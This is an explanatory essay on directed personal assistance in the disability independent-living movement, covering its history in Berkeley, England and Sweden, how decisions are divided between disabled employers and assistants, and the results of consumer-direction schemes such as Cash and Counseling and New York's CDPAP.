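# Directed personal assistance in the disability independent-living movement, and what it implies for AI assistants that follow instructions

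## What directed personal assistance is and where it came from

In directed personal assistance, disabled people are in charge of the daily help they receive. Someone who cannot get out of bed, wash, dress or cook without help chooses the helper, sets the tasks and gives the instructions, and the helper carries them out. The independent-living movement, which disabled people started in California in the 1960s and early 1970s, developed the arrangement as an alternative to nursing homes, unpaid help from relatives and professionally managed home care. It has been a legal right in Sweden since 1994.

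A story from a 1986 conference in Stockholm shows how directed personal assistance differs from ordinary care. Adolf Ratzka, who brought the independent-living movement's ideas to Sweden, retells it in a history published by the Independent Living Institute. A woman at the conference said she had lost two days of work earlier that week. She lived in cluster housing, a group of ten to fifteen adapted municipal flats whose tenants shared one staff. One morning many of the staff were absent, and the worker who came to her did not know her routine. She was still in bed when the special transport service arrived. The driver could not wait, and the service needed two days' notice for another ride, so she had to take sick leave or holiday.

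Now suppose the same woman has a personal assistant. She needs the same help with getting up, washing and dressing, but she chose the assistant, taught the routine herself, and set the starting time to fit when the car arrives. If they run late, she decides what to leave out. If the assistant falls ill, as a municipal worker also might, she has to find a replacement. That is a real burden, but she calls someone from her own list who has probably worked for her before.

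A caregiver is a helper whose job includes judging what the helped person needs and acting on that judgment. When staff were short in the Stockholm flats, the workers often had time only for what they themselves thought most necessary. A personal assistant does paid work that a disabled person chooses and directs. The disabled employer is the disabled person who recruits, trains and directs the assistant and can dismiss them, even where a cooperative or a council is the legal employer. The direction model is this arrangement, in which the disabled person decides what to do and the assistant does it.

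### Ratzka's definition

Ratzka set out the movement's working definition in *Towards an operational definition of Personal Assistance* (Independent Living Institute, 1997). By his definition, assistance is personal when the user chooses the workers and their tasks, and decides when, where and how the work is done. In his words, "the user is the boss", so the user must be able to recruit, train, schedule, supervise and, if necessary, fire the assistants.

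Ratzka used "personal" to mean that one person, the user, has the power to decide. The intimacy of the tasks does not distinguish personal assistance, since municipal home helpers also helped people in the shower. Ratzka later widened the definition to cover people who buy assistance from a company instead of employing assistants themselves, as long as they can choose how much control and responsibility to take on. He accepted from the start that people with learning or mental disabilities would need someone else's support to direct their assistants.

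He counts any task the person would have done alone without the disability. This includes bathing and cooking, but also a job, business trips, the practical side of raising small children and help for ageing parents. Conventional home care is much narrower. As Mladenov, Elder-Woodward and colleagues (2022) describe it, an agency or local authority assesses the need, sets a short list of mainly domestic tasks and sends whichever worker is available. That worker answers to the agency, whereas a personal assistant answers to the user. They treat the two as ends of a continuum and warn that agencies sometimes sell ordinary home care as personal assistance.

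### Institutions and the word "care"

Most people picture an institution as a large building. Ratzka defined it by the position of the person inside. We face an institution, he suggested, if:

- there is no other alternative;
- we cannot choose who assists us;
- the user has to adapt to the needs of the whole scheme;
- written and unwritten rules govern the assistance, and the user has no control over them;
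- the assistance comes only at certain hours, for certain activities or in certain places;
- several people share the staff;
- there is a hierarchy with the user at the bottom.

He did not say how many of these criteria a service must meet to count as an institution, and some of them, such as shared staff, would fit quite benign services. But he used the list to argue that home help in a person's own flat was a mobile institution, because it met most of the criteria. This surprised many Swedes, who believed that their country had largely done away with institutions. Staff could decide how high the bed was and when the person went to bed, and in summer some older people had to be in bed before five in the afternoon. Users had no right to refuse a particular helper, and women had to accept intimate help from men. In 1985 Ratzka's organisation held a contest for the disabled person with the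 most helpers in one month. The winner, who had had 67, received a season ticket to a Stockholm zoo where, according to a newspaper, the baboons decided which keepers could enter their cage.

Ratzka objected to the vocabulary for the same reason. He thought "care" suggested looking after somebody who cannot look after himself or herself, and that "carer" and "caree" left out that the "caree" decides what has to be done. He also objected to "home helper" because it implied that disabled people need support only at home. Mladenov and colleagues report that people in the movement still regard "care" as a paternalist word. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, or replacing it, for that person's own good.

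The vocabulary of personal assistance seems to have come after the practice. John Evans, an English pioneer discussed below, wrote in 1986 about his "care attendants", "carers" and "Care Proposal", though he was plainly the boss in his household. So a helper's job title is weak evidence of who is in charge.

### False independence

Rehabilitation professionals also wanted disabled people to be independent, but by this they meant managing with as little help as possible. Ratzka called the result false independence. He described people who spend the whole morning getting up, washing and dressing without help, then spend the afternoon resting so that they can get back into bed at night. They may have no job and little life outside the home, but they are proud of being independent. He added that officials encourage them because assistance costs money.

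In the movement's sense, independence means having control over one's life, not doing things without help. Ratzka compared a disabled person who employs assistants to a factory owner, who feels no shame about hiring workers and would soon be exhausted or bankrupt if he did every job himself. He pointed out that everybody delegates, as people do when they take the car to a mechanic because they lack the knowledge or time to fix it. In *The Prerequisites for Independent Living* (1984), Ratzka described the purpose of independent living in ordinary terms: growing up in one's family, going to the neighbourhood school, riding the same bus as the neighbours, having a suitable job and starting a family.

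Ratzka also claimed that too much exertion damages a disabled person's remaining muscles and nerves. He cited no studies for this, but his argument does not need them, because the lost hours are enough to support it. A harder problem is that some people may want to dress themselves, however long it takes. By Ratzka's own principle that is their decision, but his talk of "brainwashing" by rehabilitation staff leaves little room for that choice.

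### Berkeley

In 1962 Ed Roberts was admitted to the University of California at Berkeley. Polio had paralysed him at fourteen, and he spent much of his time in an iron lung, a machine that encloses the body and keeps the person breathing. According to McDonald and Oxford's *History of Independent Living*, it weighed 800 pounds, more than any student residence could support. The doctor who headed the student health service offered him a room in the campus hospital instead. Roberts recalled in *Our Man on the Moon* (2007) that he insisted on being "independent and not a patient", and that the doctor insisted he learn to hire, pay and fire his own attendants. A state programme called Aid to the Totally Disabled supplied the money.

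He was not good at it at first. He took six months to dismiss his first attendant, even though the help was poor and the two lived in angry silence. Strangers did not treat him as the one in charge either. Restaurant staff would look past him and ask the attendant, "What would he like?"

Other students followed, among them John Hessler, who had spent more than five years in a county hospital after breaking his neck. By 1969 there were twelve students. *Becoming the Rolling Quads* (Danforth, 2018) describes them hiring, training and supervising their own attendants, while ward nurses reluctantly dealt with catheters and bedsores. That year a new counsellor from the state rehabilitation department tried to remove some of them. *The History of the Berkeley Center for Independent Living (CIL)* (Zukas, 1975) reports that the counsellor thought their educational goals unfeasible and their life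 styles improper. The students organised, went to the newspapers and won. Danforth presents the episode as a revolt against paternalism. Roberts remembered the counsellor as an accountant at heart who wanted to cut costs. If he was right, her motive was not paternalistic, though the effect on the students she tried to remove would have been the same.

The students then designed their own services. They considered a communal house run by its residents but dropped the idea because it would cost too much. In 1970 federal money paid for a student programme with a pool of attendants, wheelchair repair and help in dealing with agencies. Five of its nine staff were blind or had extensive disabilities. So many people from the town asked for help that a second organisation was needed, and the Center for Independent Living opened in 1972, funded at first by small donations and benefit poker games.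 Zukas, one of the founders, gives three principles behind it: disabled people know best what they need and how to meet the need, a comprehensive programme serves them better than scattered services, and they should be fully part of their community.

The Online Archive of California lists Roberts, Hale Zukas and Jan McEwan Brown as the centre's founders, and Berkeleyside (2022) describes students and townspeople joining forces to create it. Popular histories often call Roberts the father of the movement, but Danforth thinks journalists have romanticised his leadership. The centre was widely copied, and Danforth counts more than four hundred such centres in the United States.

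### Le Court

The push for directed personal assistance in England began at Le Court, a residential home in Hampshire belonging to the Cheshire Foundation, a charity. In the early 1960s, its residents had used strikes and the press to win a share in running it. John Evans, who had broken his neck in 1975, arrived in August 1978 after an arrangement with two friends ended, and he told everyone he would be leaving. The following year, he and a few other residents formed Project 81, named for the year by which they meant to leave, 1981, which was also the UN's International Year for Disabled People.

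In his own account, which SPECTRUM's *From Le Court to Strasbourg* reprints, the proposal was simple. The authorities were paying Le Court to support the residents. If they handed over a fraction of that money, the residents could find another way of meeting their needs. Health officials could imagine such support only from medically trained staff, and some called the residents' demands selfish. They had Evans and a friend spend a week in a hospital bungalow to prove that they could cope. (The main difficulty, Evans wrote, was keeping their attendants in beer money.)

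The group first planned to share a house. Ken and Maggie Davis, a disabled couple who already had their own flat, warned that it might become another institution, and Evans eventually dropped the idea. A tour of American independent-living centres in 1981 removed most of his remaining fears. In March 1983 he sent social services a written estimate of the physical, domestic and social help he needed. They took five months to approve it, and in December he moved into a council flat with a live-in attendant. Le Court itself passed the money on to him. He found it a hassle to keep phoning around for cover, and at one point he went through six main attendants in six months. Even so, he wrote that the move had exceeded all his expectations, and he put the change down to "control and choice".

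### Stockholm

Ratzka had lived both ways. He caught polio in 1961 and spent five years in a Munich institution where staff regulated even his visits to the toilet. In 1966 he moved to Los Angeles to study. The Bavarian government sent him money for assistance, which he used to hire fellow students. He learned to manage them by trial and error over several years. When he moved to Sweden in 1973, he was puzzled that many disabled Swedes had no work and few social relationships, though the welfare state was far more generous than California's. They took this to be a natural result of disability. He found another explanation when his research grant ran out and he had to use municipal home help, which he told Time (1998) was provided on the authorities' terms.

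He proposed direct payments, public money that goes to disabled people to buy assistance themselves instead of receiving a service arranged by an authority. After a conference in December 1983, at which Roberts spoke, a small group founded the Stockholm Cooperative for Independent Living, known as STIL. Only people who needed assistance could be members. *Personal Assistance in Sweden* (Westberg, 2010) describes the pilot project that began in January 1987 with 23 participants. The cooperative was the legal employer and handled wages, taxes and insurance, while each member recruited, trained, scheduled and supervised their own assistants. The city paid what it would otherwise have spent on home help.

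Much of the opposition came from people who considered themselves allies. The municipal workers' union feared that disabled employers would exploit its members. Established disability organisations had spent years on cluster housing and wanted to improve it with better-trained staff. Other critics thought the scheme suited only an articulate elite with physical disabilities. STIL had expected this objection and had included children and a young man with Down's syndrome in the pilot. Some on the left saw the scheme as privatisation. Ratzka replied that the state should go on paying, but that some decisions, such as when to use the toilet, are private under any political system and must be made quickly by the person concerned.

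In 1989 the city made the arrangement permanent by one vote. Bengt Westerberg, a Liberal politician who had met the group in 1986, became minister for social affairs in 1991 and carried the idea into national law. Since January 1994 Swedes with extensive disabilities have had a right to personal assistance that does not depend on income. Westberg notes that the user chooses the assistant, decides who employs them, and decides when, where and how the help takes place.

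### The social model and Article 19

The three groups shared the social model of disability, which holds that the main problem is the barriers a society has put up or failed to remove. New Politics' *Empowering People with Disabilities* gives missing wheelchair ramps, missing attendant services and stereotyped attitudes as examples. The medical model instead places the problem in the person's body, which professionals should repair or manage. Until 1969 Berkeley had no ramps at street corners, and officials asked Roberts why the city needed any, since they never saw disabled people out there. Once there were ramps, people in wheelchairs could use the main shopping street, though their bodies had not changed.

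On this view, the lack of an assistant is a barrier like the lack of a ramp, and providing an assistant is a matter of civil rights more than of charity or treatment. The comparison is limited because an assistant is also a person, with working hours, opinions and rights.

International law has adopted much of the movement's argument. Article 19 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes disabled people's equal right to live in the community, to choose where and with whom they live, and to have access to support that includes personal assistance. The committee that monitors the treaty interpreted the article in its General Comment No. 5 (2017). The comment covers governments' duty to replace institutions with independent-living services, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Adopts General Comment* (2017).

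The United Nations committee's general comment defines living independently as disabled people having the means to exercise choice and control and to "make all decisions concerning their lives", down to daily routine, clothing and hygiene. It describes personal assistance as "person-directed" support and traces the idea to disabled people's own schemes. A general comment guides governments and courts but does not bind them as the treaty does. Later United Nations guidelines on closing institutions list defining elements of an institution that overlap heavily with Ratzka's: compulsory sharing of assistants, little or no influence over who they are, and a rigid routine regardless of personal preference.

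### Why the movement often preferred assistants without health training

The movement objected to the caregiver's authority to decide what the other person needs, but never to help or to kindness in giving it. It asked assistants to defer, which means acting on another person's decision in place of their own. Assistants can defer without agreeing, for example by fetching the blue shirt even if they think it's a poor choice.

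Ratzka reports that most STIL members were sceptical about hiring nurses, because nurses usually train in hospitals and nursing homes, where patients are at the bottom of the hierarchy. Members also did not see themselves mainly as sick. Non-disabled people with an illness carry out much of their treatment at home without a nurse, and members claimed the same freedom, with assistants working under their direction. In Berkeley, many of the early attendants were conscientious objectors to the Vietnam War who were doing civilian service instead of military service.

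Evans gave a more practical reason. He found that people with experience learned the work faster but could arrive "determined to tell me how things are done". He usually preferred someone with no background in care, who would start from the assumption that he was responsible for himself. This was only a rule of thumb, since Lotte, the attendant who helped him through the move and his first six months of freedom, had been working at Le Court when he met her, and he remembered her very warmly.

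Ratzka thought the preference had limits too. Some users have several disabilities, including cognitive or psychiatric conditions, and need assistants with specialised knowledge that the users may not be able to teach.

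## Dividing decisions between the disabled person and the assistant

The direction model assumes that one person can make a decision and another can carry it out. The ethicist Bart Collopy named these two parts in 1988, in his work on long-term care. He thought conflicts over autonomy in that setting often began because people missed basic distinctions between meanings of the word. He described six pairs of contrasting meanings and used case studies to show how each could cause ethical problems. Two of the pairs matter most for personal assistance.

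The first pair is decisional and executional autonomy, which are the ability and freedom to decide what should happen and to carry out that decision, respectively. A man with paralysed arms can decide to shave off his beard but cannot do it alone. Cardol, de Jong and Ward (2002), in *On autonomy and participation in rehabilitation*, called this distinction crucial for rehabilitation too.

The second pair is direct and delegated autonomy. Moilanen, Suhonen and Kangasniemi (2024) explain in *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* that people sometimes decide and act for themselves and sometimes freely authorise others to do so. The man with the beard can delegate only the shaving, or he can also tell his assistant to choose the style of moustache. The home-help workers in Stockholm who did only what they thought most necessary also chose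 for someone else, but nobody had authorised them. Someone who has delegated a choice can take it back simply by saying "stop".

Nursing-home residents also delegate decisions. *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes* (2023) lists "transferring autonomy to others" as one of six elements of residents' autonomy in daily life. But residents could keep their autonomy only when staff, family and friends responded to signals of what the residents needed.

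Other writers use different words for these ideas. *Living with Uncertainty*, a study of older people in Sweden, separates self-determination (deciding according to one's own will) from independence (carrying out the decision). The movement rejected this sense of "independence". Another Swedish study, *Perceptions of self-determination and quality of life among Swedish home care recipients*, defines decisional autonomy to include carrying out one's choices, which Collopy had separated from making them.

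### From "cannot do" to "cannot decide"

The restaurant staff saw that Ed Roberts could not move much, concluded that he could not order lunch, and asked his attendant what he would like. Collopy's distinction shows why this inference is wrong. Whether someone can lift a fork depends on nerves and muscles, which have no bearing on whether he knows what he wants to eat.

Professionals make the same mistake with more serious results. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, quotes a later warning from Collopy that people may take "physical frailty as cognitive frailty" in older clients. She describes how this can happen at hospital discharge. A doctor says the patient would not be safe at home, perhaps without having seen her out of bed. Therapists with heavy caseloads may agree based on her chart. Her family then has two days to choose a facility, even though the patient has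 been making decisions about her treatment all week.

Maitland adds that staff most often question a frail patient's capacity to decide when the patient disagrees with their recommendations. Disagreement is a bad test of capacity, because a patient who must agree to count as capable can only choose what the staff recommend.

Some conditions, including some strokes, affect both movement and judgment, so a physical difficulty can be a reason to check whether someone also needs help with decisions, but it is not enough to show that they do. Collopy also thought that an older person might be able to decide in some areas of life and not in others, so people who need help with some decisions may still direct much of their day. The Socialist Health Association's *Social care must not disable people with intellectual disabilities* (2016) likewise warns against confusing practical skills with the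 right to choose.

At least one scheme distinguishes between making decisions and performing tasks in its entry requirements. Concepts of Independence is a user-run organisation in New York that has offered directed assistance since 1980. According to its *Consumer Directed Personal Assistance Guide*, members must be "self-directing", meaning able to make informed choices (if necessary with a guardian or another adult), organise their surroundings to carry out those choices, understand the consequences and take responsibility for them. The definition does not require members to be able to do any of the tasks themselves.

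The disabled person may also do part of a task and leave the rest to the assistant. In *Creating Visions*, a training guide for assistants in Michigan, Burton (1994) criticises the "all or nothing" attitude that a person either can perform a task or can't. Someone who cannot cook a meal may be able to stir a sauce. Burton tells assistants to assume that employers will say how much of a task they want to do themselves.

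### Dividing up a dinner

Suppose Ruth, who uses a wheelchair and has little strength in her arms, has invited four friends to dinner on Saturday. Her assistant, Sam, will do the shopping and most of the cooking. One guest is allergic to peanuts. The table shows one way to divide the choices.

| Choice | Who makes it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Ruth | Chicken curry, rice and a cucumber salad |
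| Budget | Ruth | £40 for all the food |
| Brands and pack sizes | Sam, by standing permission | Whatever he likes within the £40 |
| Cooking method | Ruth | The onions brown slowly for half an hour, as her mother did them |
| Knife, pan and order of chopping | Sam, by standing permission | Whatever suits his hands |
| Ruth's own share of the work | Ruth | She mixes the salad dressing |
| Seasoning | Ruth, when Sam asks | He brings her a spoonful, and she says what to add |
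| Serving time | Ruth | Half past seven |
| When to start each dish | Sam, by standing permission | He works back from half past seven |
| What to do if guests are late | Ruth, when Sam asks | She decides whether to wait |
| A missing garnish | Sam, by standing permission | He leaves it out or buys another herb |
| A missing main ingredient, or any substitute that might contain nuts | Ruth, when Sam asks | He phones her from the shop |
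| A burning pan | Sam, by standing permission | He turns off the heat, then tells her |

Ruth and her assistant, Sam, each make some decisions about what to cook and some about how to cook it. Ruth cares how the onions are prepared but not which knife Sam uses. She sets the time of the meal, and he works out when to start the rice. If an ingredient is missing, he may use his judgment up to a limit, beyond which he has to phone her.

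Sam asks about the seasoning because Ruth can't decide how much salt the curry needs until she tastes it, which takes a few seconds. Sam doesn't ask about the burning pan because the onions would be black by the time she answered, and her answer is obvious. The phone call about the main ingredient takes longer, but a wrong guess could spoil the dinner or make a guest ill.

Another employer, who finds cooking boring, might handle the same dinner by saying, "Make something nice for five, no nuts, under £40," and going off to read. That person makes far fewer decisions than Ruth but is just as much in charge, because they chose to hand over the rest and are free to come back and change the plan. So a person's control depends more on who decided how to divide the decisions than on how many that person makes.

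### Why no instruction is complete

However carefully Ruth gives her instructions, Sam will have to use some judgment, because he also has to interpret any detail she adds. If she tells him to chop the onions, she hasn't said how finely. If she says "finely", he still has to decide how fine that is, and what to do with an onion that has a soft brown patch. If she adds a sentence about soft patches, he has to judge which patches are soft enough to count.

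Nor can anyone list in advance everything that might go wrong. The shop may have no chicken, or a guest may bring a friend.

A less obvious reason is that people don't know all their own preferences. Maitland reports the philosopher George Agich's view that most everyday decisions are habits, which people don't experience as decisions. Ruth may never have thought about which way up the glasses stand in her cupboard until a new assistant puts them away upside down, so she couldn't have mentioned it beforehand.

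Even if a complete instruction were possible, it would be useless to her, because dictating every movement would take longer than cooking the meal and leave her no attention for her friends.

Sam therefore fills the gaps on Ruth's behalf, which might be called delegated discretion. Suppose he has to salt the rice while she is on the phone. He prefers food with little salt and believes less would be good for her, but he should add as much as he thinks she would. A caregiver might reasonably use less for the sake of her health.

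Burton advises assistants who are unsure to ask the employer. This is sensible, but it only helps an assistant who knows there is something to ask about. If everyone in Sam's family salts the water for rice, he may not see it as a choice, and so not ask. Many mistakes probably happen this way.

### Training, standing rules and questions

An employer can reduce these mistakes by training the assistant in detail, by laying down standing rules, or by having the assistant ask.

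Training takes the most effort at the start. If Ruth spends ninety minutes teaching Sam her curry, and this saves fifteen minutes of questions each time he makes it afterwards, she recovers the time by the sixth dinner. If he leaves after the fourth, she has lost half an hour and has to start again with someone new. John Evans, who had six main attendants in six months, would have had little chance to recover the time. Many employers also have several people to train. When Concepts of Independence wrote its guide, it had more than 420 users and more than 800 assistants on its payroll, or about two assistants per user.

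Training an assistant can convey things that are hard to put into words, such as what the onions should look like when they are done. It also makes the work faster, because the assistant rarely has to stop. In *Personally Speaking*, Carol Marfisi (2002), who has used assistants both through agencies and independently, reports a general consensus among disabled people that the user should train the assistant according to the user's own preferences. But she warns disabled people against relying for their independence on a single assistant with whom they have become "intuitively synchronized". A well-trained assistant may also carry on with a routine after the employer's wishes have changed.

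Standing rules take much less time. Ruth can write "If something is missing, buy the nearest thing under £3" on a card, and every assistant she employs can follow it without delay. But the rule can fail in cases she didn't think of. If the shop has run out of sunflower oil, the nearest thing may be groundnut oil, which is made from peanuts. Sam would have followed the rule exactly and endangered a guest. Ruth can add an exception for nuts, but a card with thirty exceptions is slow to read.

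Asking gives the most up-to-date answer and needs no preparation, but it takes time and attention when the employer may have least to spare. If Sam asks forty questions on Saturday evening and each takes fifteen seconds, they take only ten minutes in total, but Ruth is interrupted forty times in front of her guests. For someone who spells out words on a communication device, the same questions could take up most of the evening.

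The answers are not always reliable either. Marfisi writes that the need to please and be liked can make it harder to manage assistants well. Users may be "apologetic" about needing help, or hold back because they know how little the assistant earns, and those who assert themselves are often called demanding. A question such as "You don't want more chilli, do you?" makes it even harder to answer frankly. She adds that users who are firm on some days and easygoing on others may give their assistants mixed messages.

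Most employers will need a mix of training, rules and questions. Training suits the things assistants do every day, and rules suit common situations where the right response is simple. Questions are best kept for choices that the employer cares about and could not have settled earlier, or where a mistake would be hard to put right. If Sam can't reach Ruth and no rule fits, he can usually pick the option she could most easily undo and tell her afterwards. For example, he could leave out the chilli, which she can add at the table.

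The employer also bears the consequences of errors. Members of Concepts of Independence accept full responsibility for any injury or property loss resulting from what their assistants do or fail to do. This is a heavy burden, but it is also a reason to let them choose which decisions to make themselves and which to leave to their assistants.

### When the method matters as much as the result

One could object that the distinction between deciding and carrying out is too neat, because how someone does a thing often matters as much as what they do. For Ruth, a curry with hastily fried onions is not her mother's curry. In a kosher kitchen, using the wrong pan can ruin the meal. Wetle (1995), in *Long-Term Care*, notes that home-care clients are used to having tasks done in specific ways, while their helpers bring their own values, preferences and work styles. If every detail can matter, it seems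 that either the assistant is making decisions all day or the employer has to control every movement.

This is not a serious problem, because decisional autonomy is about who settles a question, whether the question is what to do or how to do it. Burton says that the employer chooses how to accomplish daily activities, and that assistants in most cases should not make judgments about how to perform a task. Once Ruth cares about the onions, how to brown them is her decision. She doesn't have to control every movement, and is happy to leave the many she doesn't care about to Sam.

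The reply has a limit, however. Ruth can decide that Sam should help her into her good shirt gently and without hurrying her, but even clear instructions can't make him gentle, skilled or tactful. So a person can have full decisional autonomy and still not get what she decided on, because the quality of the work depends on the assistant. Training helps a little, but she controls these qualities mainly by choosing whom to hire and keep.

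## Setting up a scheme and judging whether it works

Few people who need daily help can afford to pay for it, so they can usually hire an assistant only if a public scheme gives them the money. An official first assesses how much help a person needs and works out a budget. The person then decides who will be the legal employer, finds and trains an assistant, and arranges for someone to run the payroll. The scheme later reviews whether the budget is still right.

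Researchers have studied these steps closely in Cash and Counseling, a programme that Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida began introducing in December 1998. It was for people who qualified for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Instead of an agency's services, they received a monthly allowance and a counselor who advised them on using it. American policymakers call publicly funded help that the user manages "consumer direction".

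### Assessment and budget

Users direct the help they receive but seldom decide how much they get. In Arkansas, nurses set the number of hours in a care plan, as they did for people who used agencies. Foster, Brown and colleagues (2003), in *Does Consumer Direction Affect the Quality of Medicaid Personal Assistance in Arkansas?*, put the average plan at about 47 hours a month and the average allowance at $320.

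Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being*, give the formula. The state multiplied the hours in the plan by $8, and then by a discount factor that averaged 86 percent. For the average plan this comes to:

47 hours × $8 × 0.86 = about $323

Arkansas paid agencies $12.36 an hour but based the allowance on $8 an hour, and the $4.36 difference went towards counselors and bookkeeping. The state also reduced the number of hours it counted, so 47 planned hours became about 40 paid ones. It wanted the allowance to match the care an agency would have delivered, which was less than planned because workers failed to turn up or clients went into hospital.

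The discount factor depended on the agency's record and ranged from 70 to 91 percent. The same 47-hour plan could therefore be worth from $263 to $342 a month. This seems unfair, because people whose agency had often let them down would get a smaller allowance when they left it.

A woman with a monthly allowance of $320 who spent $8 an hour on her assistant, including the employer's taxes, could buy 40 hours of help a month, or a little over nine a week. If she had to offer $10 to find anyone, she could buy 32. She could take up to a tenth of the allowance in cash for things like taxi fares. She could also save $40 a month for a washing machine, which would leave her 35 hours of help at $8 while she saved, and she might need less help with laundry afterwards. Her counselor had to approve a spending plan covering all this. From July 2002, the state took back savings above one and a half months'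 allowance unless the user had named a purchase.

England piloted individual budgets from 2005, using a different kind of assessment. *Older people's experiences of cash-for-care schemes* (Moran, Glendinning and colleagues, 2012) describes how people assessed their own needs, with a care manager's help if they wanted it, and a standard formula turned the result into a sum of money. The formula was meant to be transparent, but *The national evaluation of the Individual Budget Programme* reports that few people understood how officials had arrived at their budget.

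### Employer, assistant and payroll

In Cash and Counseling, users were the legal employers of the people they hired. The organisation itself was the employer at STIL in Stockholm and Concepts of Independence in New York. *In-Home Supportive Services for the Elderly and Disabled* (1999), a report from the US health department, describes other arrangements. Some Californian counties were setting up "public authorities", non-profit bodies that act as the official employer so that assistants have someone to bargain with over pay. Massachusetts sent the money to independent living centres and left users to pay their workers. Some users filed taxes as employers, while others treated their assistants as self-employed.

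In Maryland, users officially hired their own workers, but nurses under contract to the state trained and supervised them, and most users seem to have picked whomever the nurse recommended. Users could not hire relatives, even cousins. The department cites earlier surveys in which people in Michigan, where the rules were much looser, reported more choice and satisfaction than people in Maryland. So a right to hire may give users little control if a professional still chooses the candidates and supervises the work.

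Recruitment is often the hardest step. Schemes sometimes keep a register of workers, but users mostly have to find their own. Almost everyone in Arkansas hired relatives or friends, though not a spouse. *Cash & Counseling* (Brown, Carlson and colleagues, 2007), the final report on all three states, found that people who chose to leave the programme usually did so within a few months, because they could not find or replace a worker. The schemes left training largely to the user, with advice from counselors. In Massachusetts, the independent living centres taught users how to manage their workers.

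Most users were happy to give up the paperwork. In Arkansas, a fiscal intermediary, an organisation that pays the wages and withholds the taxes, handled it for nearly everyone. New Jersey offered free training to people who wanted to run their own payroll, but none of them took the state's required exam. The intermediary also checked time sheets against the spending plan before it paid, and Brown and colleagues report very few cases of fraud or abuse.

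Users who could not or did not want to manage all this could appoint a representative, usually a relative or friend. About half of the older people in the Arkansas study and about a quarter of the younger ones did so. Arkansas and New Jersey did not let the representative also be the paid assistant, since that person would have been supervising their own work. Florida did, because its programme included children, whose parents both look after them and speak for them.

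Finally, somebody has to review the plan as the person's needs change. In Arkansas the counselor did this, and also visited users at home and telephoned them every month.

### Rights and schemes in different countries

In the United States, states run consumer-direction programmes, and each state sets its own rules. *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* (Mahoney and Putnam, 2019) reports that more than 1.1 million Americans were managing their own services by 2019.

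Britain introduced direct payments for disabled adults of working age in 1997 and extended them to older people in 2000. Most people used the money to employ personal assistants instead of using home care. Moran and colleagues report that few older people took up the payments. Some older people worried about recruiting staff and doing the paperwork, and some care managers were too cautious or paternalistic to suggest the payments. Individual budgets were supposed to be easier to use. Users could hold the money themselves or leave it with a care manager, a service provider or another third party. They could also spend it more freely, for example on a trip to a café with a friend instead of a hot meal delivered by the council.

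Sweden and Norway make assistance a legal right, but only for people with extensive needs. In Sweden the state pays if basic needs such as washing, dressing and eating take more than twenty hours a week, and the municipality pays if they take less. Court rulings have narrowed what counts as a basic need, and the number of people with state-funded assistance fell from about 16,000 in 2015 to under 14,000 in the early 2020s. Norway's right dates from 2015 and covers people under 67 who need at least 32 hours of help a week over the long term. Those who need between 25 and 32 hours are also covered, unless the municipality can show that providing the assistance would cost it substantially more.

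The average plan in Arkansas came to about eleven hours a week. Someone with that plan would be far below Norway's threshold and could not get state funding in Sweden. The Nordic systems give a stronger guarantee to people who need a lot of help, while the American programmes reach many people who need only a little.

### New York since 2025

Much can depend on how a scheme handles payroll, as New York's experience shows. The state's Consumer Directed Personal Assistance Program (CDPAP) lets people on Medicaid hire and direct their own assistants. Users once dealt with one of more than 600 fiscal intermediaries (Kapoor, 2025, *With consistent oversight, New York's CDPAP is stronger than ever*). In 2025 the state replaced them all with a single company, Public Partnerships LLC (PPL). Westchester County's *Working with PPL in NY CDPAP* told users and assistants that they had to switch.

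Kapoor, who defends the change, argues that parts of the old programme were no longer under control. Empire Report's *New York's CDPAP Reform Is Delivering Results for Patients, Workers and Taxpayers*, a 2026 opinion piece, reports that the programme has more than 200,000 users and 260,000 assistants. It also cites a January 2026 survey in which satisfaction with the company averaged 4.31 out of 5, up from 4.04 the year before. PPL (2026), which published the survey, reports nearly 95,000 responses from users, their representatives and assistants.

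New York Caring Majority (2026), a campaign group of disabled people, older people, family caregivers and home-care workers, disagrees. It claims that as many as 90,000 users and 150,000 assistants have left because the company failed to pay people properly, and that most of them switched to ordinary home care, which costs more. The group also disputes the governor's claim that the change saved $1.2 billion, because she has published no details. In June 2026 the company agreed to a $160 million settlement with assistants over their wages. The same month, the US Department of Justice sued the state and the company, alleging fraud in the contract, the bidding and the transition (Watkins, 2026, *DOJ sues New York, PPL for alleged CDPAP 'fraud scheme'*).

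The two sides' figures could both be right, because one counts people still in the programme and the other counts those who left. The survey probably missed many of the unhappiest people because they had left. It also measured satisfaction with a payroll company, not control over one's help. But the settlement is hard to reconcile with a smooth transition. Users kept the right to choose and direct their assistants throughout, but that right is of little use if an assistant has to quit because nobody has paid her. The assistants may soon have more bargaining power, since Watkins (2026), in *CDPAP workers could take part in historic union vote by year's end*, reported that they might vote on joining a union before the end of 2026.

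### The Arkansas trial

Supporters of consumer direction expected people to be happier if they chose their own helpers. Critics feared that frail people would come to harm without a nurse or an agency to supervise. Cash and Counseling tested both claims with a randomised trial in each of its three states.

In Arkansas, 2,008 adults volunteered. After a first interview, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned about half to be offered an allowance and the rest to receive agency services as usual. It telephoned both groups nine months later and completed 1,739 interviews, 473 about people under 65 and 1,266 about older people. The researchers analyzed everyone as part of their original group, including people who never received an allowance or had gone back to an agency. This protects the comparison, because otherwise the allowance group would have lost the people who had struggled with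 the allowance.

The table gives some of the results from Foster and colleagues, in percent.

| Outcome | 18–64, allowance | 18–64, agency | 65 and over, allowance | 65 and over, agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with overall care | 71 | 42 | 68 | 54 |
| Dissatisfied with overall care | 6 | 31 | 6 | 10 |
| Paid helper neglected them | 14 | 34 | 11 | 26 |
| Paid helper did not come as scheduled | 8 | 29 | 18 | 30 |
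| Unmet need for help with washing, eating and the like | 26 | 41 | 36 | 37 |
| Unmet need for help around the house | 41 | 56 | 38 | 47 |
| Paid helper gave unwanted help | 40 | 37 | 33 | 33 |
| Fell in the past month | 28 | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| Bedsores appeared or got worse | 6 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Very satisfied with how they were spending their lives | 43 | 23 | 56 | 37 |

These are large effects for a social programme. Reports of neglect fell by 58 percent in both age groups, and dissatisfaction among younger people nearly disappeared. The allowance did less to reduce unmet needs, especially for older people, who were as likely as before to lack help with washing and eating.

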